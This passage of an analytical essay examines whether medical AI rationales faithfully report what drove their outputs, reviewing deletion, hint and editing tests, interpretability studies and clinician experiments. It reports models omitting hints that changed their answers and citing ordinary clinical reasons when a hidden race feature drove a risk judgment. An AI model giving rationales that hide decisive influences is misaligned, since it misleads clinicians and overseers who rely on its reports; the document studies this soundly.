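If the calf is on the list, the doctor still can't be sure that the model used it properly. Chan points out that knowing what a model took into account does not reveal which details weighed heavily. The model might have given the calf almost no weight because the other inputs already conveyed the same information, in which case 10% is right, or because few training records mentioned calves, in which case 10% is too low. Again, comparing the model's predictions with what happened to patients with swollen calves is the way to find out whether 10% is too low.

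An item on the list can also reflect something other than what its name suggests. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* gives the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Doctors tend to order the test when they already suspect a heart attack, so a model can learn to predict heart attacks from the fact that someone ordered it. A doctor who sees "troponin" on the list may assume the model used the test result. If she then raises the predicted probability because she suspects a heart attack, she may be counting her own suspicion twice.

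A list of inputs is least useful when a language model reads the whole record, because the list is then the whole record. Suppose a nurse has typed "left calf swollen" in the middle of a long note. The model had access to those words, but they may not have affected its answer. The doctor needs a faithful and complete rationale to tell whether the swelling already raised the model's estimate. If it did, she should not raise the estimate again, but otherwise she should raise it herself.

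An unfaithful rationale would be worse than none here. A language model could write a sensible sentence about the swollen calf even if the swelling had not affected its 10% estimate. The doctor would conclude that the estimate already accounted for the swelling, leave the estimate unchanged and send the man home without the drug.

Software could test this directly by deleting the nurse's words and running the model again. If the model multiplied the odds by four because of the calf, removing the words should lower the odds from 1:9 (10%) to 1:36 (just under 3%). If the estimate stays at 10%, those words made no difference, although the model might have found the same fact in the referral letter. Few doctors would have time to do this themselves, but a hospital could build the test into its software for findings that often change treatment.

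### Answering for the result

If a patient dies, the doctor will have to account for what she did. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians. One asked how a doctor could feel comfortable with that responsibility "when it's not your own thought". Amann and colleagues worry that doctors will follow opaque systems just to protect themselves from blame.

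*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) illustrates the problem with an invented but plausible case. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department feeling weak and mildly confused. Software rates her risk of sepsis as low, so senior doctors see other patients first, and a few hours later she goes into septic shock. She had been taking a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, and the model relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis. Investigators try to find out why the model gave so little weight to her confusion, but the vendor refuses to disclose how it works.

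The doctor and the investigators need different information. It would have helped the doctor to know that the model relied on heart rate, because she knows that beta-blockers lower it. The vendor could have told every doctor in advance, in one sentence, that the model relies on heart rate. The investigators need to know what happened in this woman's case and whether it will happen again.

Being responsible for a decision also doesn't usually require knowing how every source of information works. Doctors answer for decisions they base on laboratory results, and about a third of the Dutch clinicians said they would trust a tested and approved device in the same way. Without knowing the model's reasons, a doctor can still say whether she examined her patient, knew the software's limits and had good grounds for relying on it. She can't explain why the model made a mistake, but it would be unfair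 to expect her to.

Some people think this argument confuses unexplained advice with automated decisions. Pierce and colleagues quote a definition under which decision support systems "do not themselves perform clinical decision making". If the software only advises, the doctor decides for her own reasons and has to defend those.

This objection is correct about what the software is for, but doctors do not always use it that way. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) describes a study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists who used AI in three departments of a teaching hospital. In one department, the radiologists worked to reconcile the AI's findings with their own. In the other two, they either accepted its output without scrutiny or dismissed it without engaging with it, which Lebovitz considers no different in effect from automation. The departments differed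 because radiologists reading chest CTs could scroll through neighbouring slices and compare earlier scans, while those reading a single X-ray of a hand had almost nothing to check. The software therefore remained an adviser where doctors had other evidence to test it against, even though they did not know the model's reasons.

### Whether doctors' own reasons are faithful

London's objection that doctors may construct their own reasons after deciding has some support from psychology. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people were wrong about what had caused their own choices. In one, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

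Adams sets out the objection as a dilemma. If medicine must avoid decisions that nobody can explain, it must avoid many decisions doctors make every day. If the rule applies only to AI, it looks like a double standard. Adams replies, following the philosopher Uwe Peters, that doctors absorb the norms of their profession as they train, so other people can find the reasons for a decision in those norms even when the doctor can't state them.

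Professional norms seem to be little help with an individual patient. They explain why doctors in general worry about clots after knee surgery, but not why a particular doctor scanned one woman and sent the next one home. We can also explain a model's behaviour from its surroundings. The asthma term in the pneumonia model made sense once people knew that the hospital sent asthmatic patients to intensive care.

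Hanhart and Zohar accept that human expertise is opaque, but they see three differences between a colleague and a model. Doctors can question a colleague and hold her to account. Different colleagues make different mistakes, while a model makes the same mistake for a whole class of patients in every hospital that uses it. And a colleague judges the particular patient, while the evidence for a model comes from a population.

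The last difference is the least convincing, because doctors reason from populations whenever they apply the results of a trial. The point about repeated mistakes is much stronger. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, which missed 67% of septic patients in one external validation. But, as with shortcut learning, this is mainly a reason to study the model across many patients.

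Being able to question a colleague matters too, and *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* (2019) relies on the same difference between colleagues and models. That difference is less clear now that a doctor can also question a language model and get a fluent answer. The model's answer may not be faithful, but if Nisbett and Wilson are right, the colleague's may not be either. Much of the value of asking a colleague doesn't depend on faithfulness, because her answer gives the doctor something to check, and having to answer may make her look at the case again.

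To avoid double counting, though, the doctor only has to ask a colleague, "Did you see his calf?" The colleague can usually answer correctly. People can remember what they looked at even if they are poor judges of what influenced them. A language model would be at a real disadvantage if it could not answer this question as reliably as a tired colleague.

### What clinicians say they want

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian critical care. The clinicians valued explanations in complex or unfamiliar cases and when they were getting to know a tool. They expected to need explanations less with experience, and some saw little need for them in routine tasks such as allocating beds.

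The interviewers also showed the participants two cases in which software had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate, with explanations from two methods. In one case, one method listed the vital sign that had set off the alarm as the main factor, and the other did not list it at all. This disagreement did not trouble the participants much, as long as the alert was right. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because the staff would assess the patient anyway.

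Other interviews suggest that clinicians want explanations some of the time. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), most clinicians did not particularly want to know how software interpreted a heart tracing if it was highly accurate, and one wanted "to know less" because doctors already face so much information. The doctors in *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025) wanted the AI's reasoning when its output differed from their own assessment. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians who treat HIV wanted to know why software had flagged a patient as high risk, though some felt this need more than others.

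The Dutch clinicians liked simple charts showing how much each factor had contributed, but one clinician found them "not believable" for complex decisions. Several also wanted to know how certain the model was, and about half brought up the data and testing behind it.

These small studies asked people what they would like and do not show what would improve care. Rahman's cases included only correct predictions, so they can't show how the participants would have reacted to a convincing explanation of a false alarm. Twelve of the 14 participants associated trust with agreement between the tool and their own thinking. That is understandable, but they would trust a persuasive rationale for the same reason, whether or not it gave the model's actual reasons.

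### Who needs the faithful account

People who audit and repair a system have the clearest need for its actual reasons. Amann and colleagues recommend that developers use explanations to catch shortcuts before a system reaches patients. Their example is a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for intensive care patients. They concede that explanations are better at exposing systematic errors than random ones. Auditors are well placed to find systematic errors this way because they can compare many cases and have time to run further tests.

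Auditors can also get the fault fixed. Hanhart and Zohar note that the diagnostic models they discuss do not learn from doctors who overrule them, so a doctor who spots a mistake corrects only one decision. The model will repeat the mistake unless the hospital has a way to report it. Pierce and colleagues similarly think that accuracy is usually enough for the current patient, but that researchers must keep looking for causes if future patients are to do better.

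Pierce and colleagues also admit that accuracy across a group can't reveal a mistake about one patient, so the doctor treating that patient needs to know more. Among other things, she needs to know what the model predicts. They cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, which found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models ignored urine output, the most informative part of the standard definition. A doctor could learn from good documentation which definition a model uses and, in many cases, which findings it could have used. She couldn't learn from it whether a language model that read the man's whole record took his swollen calf into account. An auditor might find that out later, but too late to help her decide about the anticoagulant tonight.

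## Do AI rationales report what drove the output?

Suppose the language model that read the man's record writes that his swollen calf makes a clot more likely. His doctor wants to know whether the swelling affected the 10% estimate. Asking the model only produces more text of the same kind, and the companies that sell the most capable models don't let outsiders examine their internal computations. Researchers therefore mostly test rationales from outside, by changing something and seeing whether the output changes.

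Researchers can delete a fact that the rationale cites, such as the nurse's words about the calf. They can add a misleading hint, such as a line saying a colleague suspects a panic attack, and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. They can also edit a fact in the question, or damage the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Most medical studies run these tests on multiple-choice exam questions because a changed answer is easy to spot.

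### Deleting the facts a rationale cites

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to give up to five steps of reasoning and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

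They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, which they take as a likely sign of unfaithful rationales. But ChatGPT got only eight of the 100 questions wrong, so its correction rate is based on very few cases, and for the other two models the difference could easily be chance. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points in all three models after the deletions.

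Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 exam questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed the mention of one concept at a time and asked again. Their causal faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

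The average was 0.233, so by this measure only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary.

The paper's worked example is the case of a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini was asked what else doctors were most likely to find. It chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which would fit DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and cited five concepts in its rationale.

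| Concept cited | Answer after removal | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged | No |
| Heart defect | Changed | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. It is unclear what the researchers removed in the last two rows. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own conclusion and does not appear in the case as the paper prints it. Low parathyroid hormone appears only among the answer options. If the researchers removed it from there, they deleted the model's answer, and the model had to choose another.

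Across the whole study, correct answers scored 0.212 and incorrect ones 0.398. Scores were also lower on easy questions than on hard ones. One model, MiniMax, scored 0.035 on the easy questions and 0.382 on the hard ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models recognise an easy question by some shortcut and then add plausible medical reasons. They also found that scores tended to fall as a model's answers became more consistent, and they warn hospitals against treating consistency as a sign of sound reasoning.

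### When either of two findings would do

A less worrying explanation is that easy questions contain more clues than anyone needs. One question that Afolabi and colleagues used describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair, and white blood cells that contain large bubbles full of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder of the immune system. Either the hair or the blood cells would be enough to pick it from the five options.

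A hypothetical model uses both findings, as a good doctor would. With neither finding, it gives the syndrome a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each finding multiplies the odds by 40, and the model chooses the syndrome whenever its probability is above 50%.

| Findings in the question | Odds | Probability | Chooses the syndrome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,600 to 4 | 99.8% | Yes |
| Only one | 40 to 4 | 91% | Yes |
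| Neither | 1 to 4 | 20% | No |

A rationale from this model that cites both the silver hair and the blood cells is completely faithful, but it scores 0 out of 2 because removing either finding alone leaves the answer unchanged.

On a harder question, each finding might multiply the odds by only 3. With both findings, the odds of the syndrome are 9 to 4, or 69%, and the model chooses it. With only one, they are 3 to 4, or 43%, so removing either finding changes the answer and the rationale scores 2 out of 2. The model used its evidence the same way on both questions and reported it equally well. Since models get more of the easy questions right, correct answers would score lower on average even if every rationale were faithful.

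Randomness pushes the scores in the same direction. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and it does so more often when it is unsure. Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times, and OpenBioLLM, the least accurate of their models, gave the same answer in only 73% of runs. Its answer therefore differed about 27% of the time with nothing removed, and its score in the removal test was 0.28. If that test involved the same randomness, nearly all of the score could be noise. Randomness can't fully explain MedGemma's score of 0.23, because that model gave the same answer in 96% of runs.

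The figures of 10% and 23.3% therefore don't measure the share of cited facts that the models used. Both research teams acknowledge part of this problem. Afolabi and colleagues call their result a lower bound because deleting one step at a time cannot capture how steps work together. Bolla and colleagues note that removing information may leave redundant clues in place.

But the redundancy objection doesn't show that the rationales are faithful. A model that ignored the silver hair and cited it anyway would also score zero for it. To tell that model from one that used the hair, researchers could delete both findings together or record the probability instead of the answer. In the example, deleting one finding lowers the probability from 99.8% to 91%, which shows that the model used it. Deleting the nurse's words about the swollen calf is therefore a better test, if the software compares probabilities.

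### Editing the question or the reasoning

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions by changing facts instead of deleting them. The researchers changed a patient's age or sex, swapped "mild" for "severe", or turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever". Then they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether its answer changed.

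For example, the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question asking which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug. In 72.9% of such edits, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. This figure covers only the 11 open models, because the researchers had not stored the reasoning of the three commercial ones.

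Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. How we interpret the result therefore depends on how much we should expect reasoning to mention a changed detail. If a patient's sex has no bearing on which drug to choose, leaving it out is harmless. The mountain sickness answer is worse, because the reasoning was about a condition that the question no longer mentioned. The rate also varied from 26% to 96%, and the model at 96% wrote so little reasoning that it had few chances to mention any detail.

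Xu and colleagues also damaged the models' written reasoning by cutting it in half, deleting a step or replacing a decisive word, then had each model continue from there. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Most models apparently didn't need the text, since they still had the question and could answer it from scratch. In another test, nine open models typically did no better when they reasoned in writing than when they answered directly.

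The paper calls such reasoning "decorative" and notes that this is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful. People often decide first and give a true reason afterwards, and a model might do the same. The man's doctor needs the sentence about his calf to be true, whether or not writing it helped the model reach 10%. But if the text plays no part in producing the estimate, she needs other evidence that the text describes the estimate correctly.

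### Hints that go unmentioned

Redundancy is less of a problem for hint tests because they are based on cases where the answer changed. If a model chooses A without a hint and B with it, the hint probably caused the change, and a rationale for B that omits the hint leaves out a decisive factor.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed it about as often as the others did. A subtler cue, three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose B in only 1 or 2% of cases.

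Following the explicit hint may be sensible in an exam, since the question writer presumably knows the answers. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) varied the hint's content and source. The study tested three models, including GPT-5.4, on 8,627 questions. It added one sentence to each question, either a false clinical claim supporting a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was right. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the false claim and 49% of the time after the bare assertion.

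An assertion attributed to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. This is worrying for hospitals, where a mistaken diagnosis can pass from one doctor's note to the next until it looks like an established fact.

On 1,153 of the questions, the researchers checked whether the models mentioned the added sentence. GPT-5.4 didn't mention the bare assertion in 87% of its responses, counting both those that followed the assertion and those that didn't. Of the responses that didn't mention it, 61% chose the wrong answer. If a referral letter says "probably a clot" and the model's rationale doesn't mention the letter, the doctor can't conclude that the letter had no influence.

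Some models write a long working text before the response that the user sees, and this text often contained the information missing from the response. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, at least 94% of working texts mentioned the added sentence, but only 7% of responses mentioned the bare assertion. Companies usually withhold the full working text of their leading models, so a doctor using one would see only the response.

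Some researchers think hint tests make rationales look worse than they are. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that omitting something is different from misreporting it. They took reasoning that a model wrote after seeing a hint it didn't mention, and attached that reasoning to the same question without the hint. The reasoning still pushed the model towards the hinted answer, so it was part of how the hint affected the answer and not just a justification added afterwards.

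They also sampled many explanations of the same answer. For one small model, the chance that at least one explanation would mention a professor's suggestion rose to nearly 90% with 16 explanations. The chance hardly rose for hints hidden in the formatting. None of these questions was medical, and most of the models were small. However, Linzmayer and Elhadad found in 40 medical cases that a hint could influence the reasoning without being mentioned in it.

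Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But a doctor reads one explanation, not 16, and if it omits the colleague's guess that decided the answer, it may mislead her even though every sentence in it is true. Barez and colleagues therefore include completeness among their conditions for a faithful rationale.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding, because they depend on the hint and on how researchers score the responses. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models acknowledged between 35.5% and 79.4% of the hints that had influenced them, depending on the type of hint. For hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with people, the rate was 53.9% when a language model judged the responses and 97.3% when an automated pipeline did.

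### From exam questions to patients

An exam question puts every relevant fact into one paragraph and lists the right answer among the options, whereas a hospital record can run to hundreds of pages, with contradictions and missing tests. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) finds that medicine's grading schemes for free-text answers and for cases that unfold over time still lack a built-in faithfulness test.

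It is hard to know which way the use of public exam questions biases the results. A model may have seen some of the questions in training. If it has memorized the answer, it doesn't need the facts of the case, and any reasons it gives will not be what produced the answer. With a new patient it would have to use the facts, so its rationale might be more faithful. But a real record also contains more that could sway a model without appearing in its rationale, such as old diagnoses and other people's opinions.

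Many of the models were also small or old when tested, and OpenAI has since replaced even GPT-5.4. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They expect hint tests to reveal less as models learn to resist hints, but GPT-5.4's 49% suggests this had not yet happened in medicine.

Their own test assumes that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with a similar patient. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model is then given a patient who differs in one or two features, such as age, and predicts the first model's answer for that patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Two other tasks cover diabetes and breast cancer recurrence, and four are not medical.

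The predictions about GPT-5.2 were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them. The explanations therefore removed about 35% of the errors (9.55 of 27.5 percentage points). The other leading models did about as well or slightly worse.

This is good evidence that explanations carry some information about the model, but less of that information seems to come from self-knowledge than the headline result suggests. The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, these substitutes removed 31.7% of the errors, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations. So most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could also produce, and a doctor could probably guess many of them too.

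The averages also hide some bad failures. About 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong conclusion. Mayne and colleagues warn that such an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. The man's doctor cannot tell whether the sentence about his calf is one of the misleading explanations.

### Evidence from inside the models

Some unfaithful rationales look normal. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined an approximate sum with memorised arithmetic facts. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer and the described method were both correct, but the model hadn't used that method.

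Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a method that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to particular kinds of text. In two small Gemma-2 models, one feature responded to mentions of Black patients, and also to cocaine use and imprisonment. The researchers strengthened this feature while the models judged from summaries of 500 hospital stays whether each patient might become belligerent.

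The share of patients the models classified as at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a similar feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models had to state each patient's race before answering, but none of their reasoning gave race as a factor. In one case the reasoning cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication instead.

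This is stronger evidence than a deletion test can give, because the researchers changed one thing and knew what it was. But the experiment is artificial, and they may have strengthened the feature more than any real record would. A newer model might also behave differently. Still, the result shows that a rationale can give ordinary clinical reasons when something much worse has changed the answer.

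A model can also hold information that it doesn't use, as Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, which warned of danger in only 65 of the 144 cases that needed urgent action (45%). Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated dangerous from harmless cases almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98.

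The gap may be smaller than it looks. Doctors wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were dangerous. The other 200 were real messages from patients, and only 12 of those were dangerous. A classifier that used only whether a doctor had written the case would therefore have an AUC of about 0.83. The COVID-19 models that relied on where an X-ray came from had the same problem.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes tell from a model's internal activity whether it would use an outside tool, such as a search engine, before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to reverse the choice, the model's reasoning often justified the new choice. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that such methods may detect only the word a model is about to write. This objection is weaker when the choice can be read before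 the reasoning begins. Neither paper studied medical decisions.

### Risk scores and heat maps

Doctors already use some tools whose rationale is faithful by construction. The Wells score, for example, helps them judge whether a patient has a clot in the lung. Among other items, it gives 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg, 1.5 for a pulse above 100, and 1.5 for recent surgery or immobilisation. A total above 4 makes a clot "likely". If the man's doctor uses this score, she knows that his swollen calf added 3 points and that she should not count it again.

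Nobody has to test whether this account is faithful, because the arithmetic is the whole computation. But the points do not show why surgery is worth 1.5, or whether they suit patients at the doctor's hospital. The woman with chest pain gets 3 points for her surgery and her pulse, assuming it is above 100, and another 3 if her doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis, for a total of 6. The decisive input may therefore be a judgment that the doctor herself can't fully explain.

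Basu and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions need models that people can interpret directly, not explanations added to opaque ones. The Wells score meets that standard because anyone can add it up. More complicated models described as interpretable need testing. Basu and colleagues also studied Steerling-8B, a language model built to pass its computations through 33,732 named medical concepts. In principle, someone could see which concepts were active and correct any wrong ones.

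In the doctor-written cases, the model had missed 85 dangers and caught 47. The researchers then adjusted the concepts most closely linked to each type of danger. Their best attempt corrected 19 of the 85 misses but lost 24 of the 47 dangers the model had caught. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 of the caught dangers. Evidently, a part of a model that has been given a medical name does not necessarily control what the name suggests.

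For images, the usual rationale is a heat map. Researchers can test one much as they test a written rationale, by covering the highlighted area and running the network again. If the output doesn't change, the area may not have mattered. But the redundancy problem applies here too, because a second sign of disease elsewhere in the image could be enough to produce the same output.

Even a heat map that passes this test shows only where the network responded, not why, as with the one that coloured the lower left lung. Heat maps are most useful for finding shortcuts confined to one part of the image, such as the lettering that DeGrave and colleagues found in the COVID-19 X-rays. Some of the traces that the hip fracture network picked up, such as differences between scanners, may be spread faintly over the whole image. A heat map could correctly highlight the hip and still not reveal that the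 network had relied on the scanner.

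## Do rationales help clinicians catch the AI's errors?

An unfaithful rationale could still protect patients if it made doctors more likely to notice that the AI was wrong. Suppose the software wrongly gives the man with the swollen calf a 10% chance of a clot and supports the number with a weak argument. His doctor might notice the weakness and reconsider whether to give him the anticoagulant. A convincing argument for the same number might lead her to send him home with less thought than if she had seen only the number. Researchers test for these effects by giving people right and wrong advice, with and without a rationale, and comparing their decisions.

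### Following wrong advice

Doctors follow wrong advice even after training in how to use AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included training in evaluating the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Doctors given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps, while those given the recommendations with errors averaged 73.3%.

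If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 23 points, double the overall difference of 11.6. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among doctors who read an error was probably larger.

Automation bias may not explain all of this loss, because the comparison group had good advice from ChatGPT on the same cases. A doctor who rejected a planted error and relied on her own judgment could still have done worse than a colleague with a correct recommendation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

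Experience only partly protects clinicians from an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, with suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

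### Explanations from a model that did not make the diagnosis

These experiments show how strongly advice can sway people, but not what a rationale adds. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared several kinds of explanation with a bare prediction. In the study, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanomas. They also saw an image classifier's predictions, ten of which were right. Some people saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

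A separate model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it each photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis to a layperson, even when the diagnosis was wrong. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier worked, so any match between its reasons and the classifier's would be a coincidence. The study therefore measures how people respond to rationales that are unfaithful by design.

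The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their answers without AI.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

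The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They came out best overall because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of photographs that the AI gets right, the two effects cancel when:

4.8 × *a* = 6.5 × (1 − *a*)

This gives *a* = 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. The explanations would improve average accuracy if the AI was right more often than that, and reduce it if the AI was right less often. This assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate AI. Most of the improvement in the study also came from recognising harmless moles, not melanomas, which can't be seen from average accuracy alone.

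People did not seem to judge the explanations by their quality. Three dermatologists had rated how correct and informative each one was. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar photographs was most noticeable among the explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly.

GPT-4V rarely invented features that weren't in the photograph. More often, it applied a vague criterion to a feature that was only partly present. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson can look at the mole and agree, but is less likely to know that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

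### Did the doctors resist?

Xu, Hu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points and the written explanation by about 18, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them.

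The researchers conclude that doctors are resilient to the AI's errors. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, "so a bad explanation gets caught", while a layperson uses the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

This account is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. For example, a doctor might mistake a photograph of Lyme disease for ringworm, then change her answer to psoriasis because the AI wrongly says so. She has followed the AI into an error, but her accuracy is unchanged because she was already wrong.

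A similar problem affects the study's measure of deference. The researchers called a participant deferential if she missed every case the AI got wrong. Doctors saw two or three such cases on average. A doctor with an 11.5% chance of getting each one right would miss them all about three-quarters of the time, even without looking at the AI's answer. The researchers found more deferential participants among 320 medical students than among the doctors, but this may partly reflect how much the students knew about skin disease. When doctors saw the AI's answer before giving their own, the share who were deferential rose most with written explanations, by 19 points.

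To find out whether doctors resist wrong advice, researchers need to count how often their final diagnosis matches the AI's wrong one.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a teaching series, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

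The 23 radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the 24 who worked without AI. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the short answer, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 14 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on adherence, the share of cases in which a clinician's decision matches the AI's advice, do not support this explanation very well. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning. If they saw the short answer, they followed it 25.0% of the time when its few words of explanation were correct and 30.6% when they were not. So radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses with the reasoning than with the short answer. They did much worse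 with the list of five, following its wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on it.

Errors in the reasoning barely affected adherence either. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it contained errors. They may have been judging the diagnosis against the scan and paying less attention to the reasoning.

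Better advice could explain much of the advantage of written-out reasoning over the short answer. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a short answer, a difference of one case in 20. Suppose the radiologists got that extra case right 90% of the time with correct advice and never with wrong advice. This alone would raise their average accuracy by 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage.

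Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference by analysing only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They note that this excludes the cases where AI help made the most difference. They also analysed all the cases, adjusting for whether the advice was right, and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning may well help, but the benefit is probably smaller than 12 points and may have little to do with catching errors.

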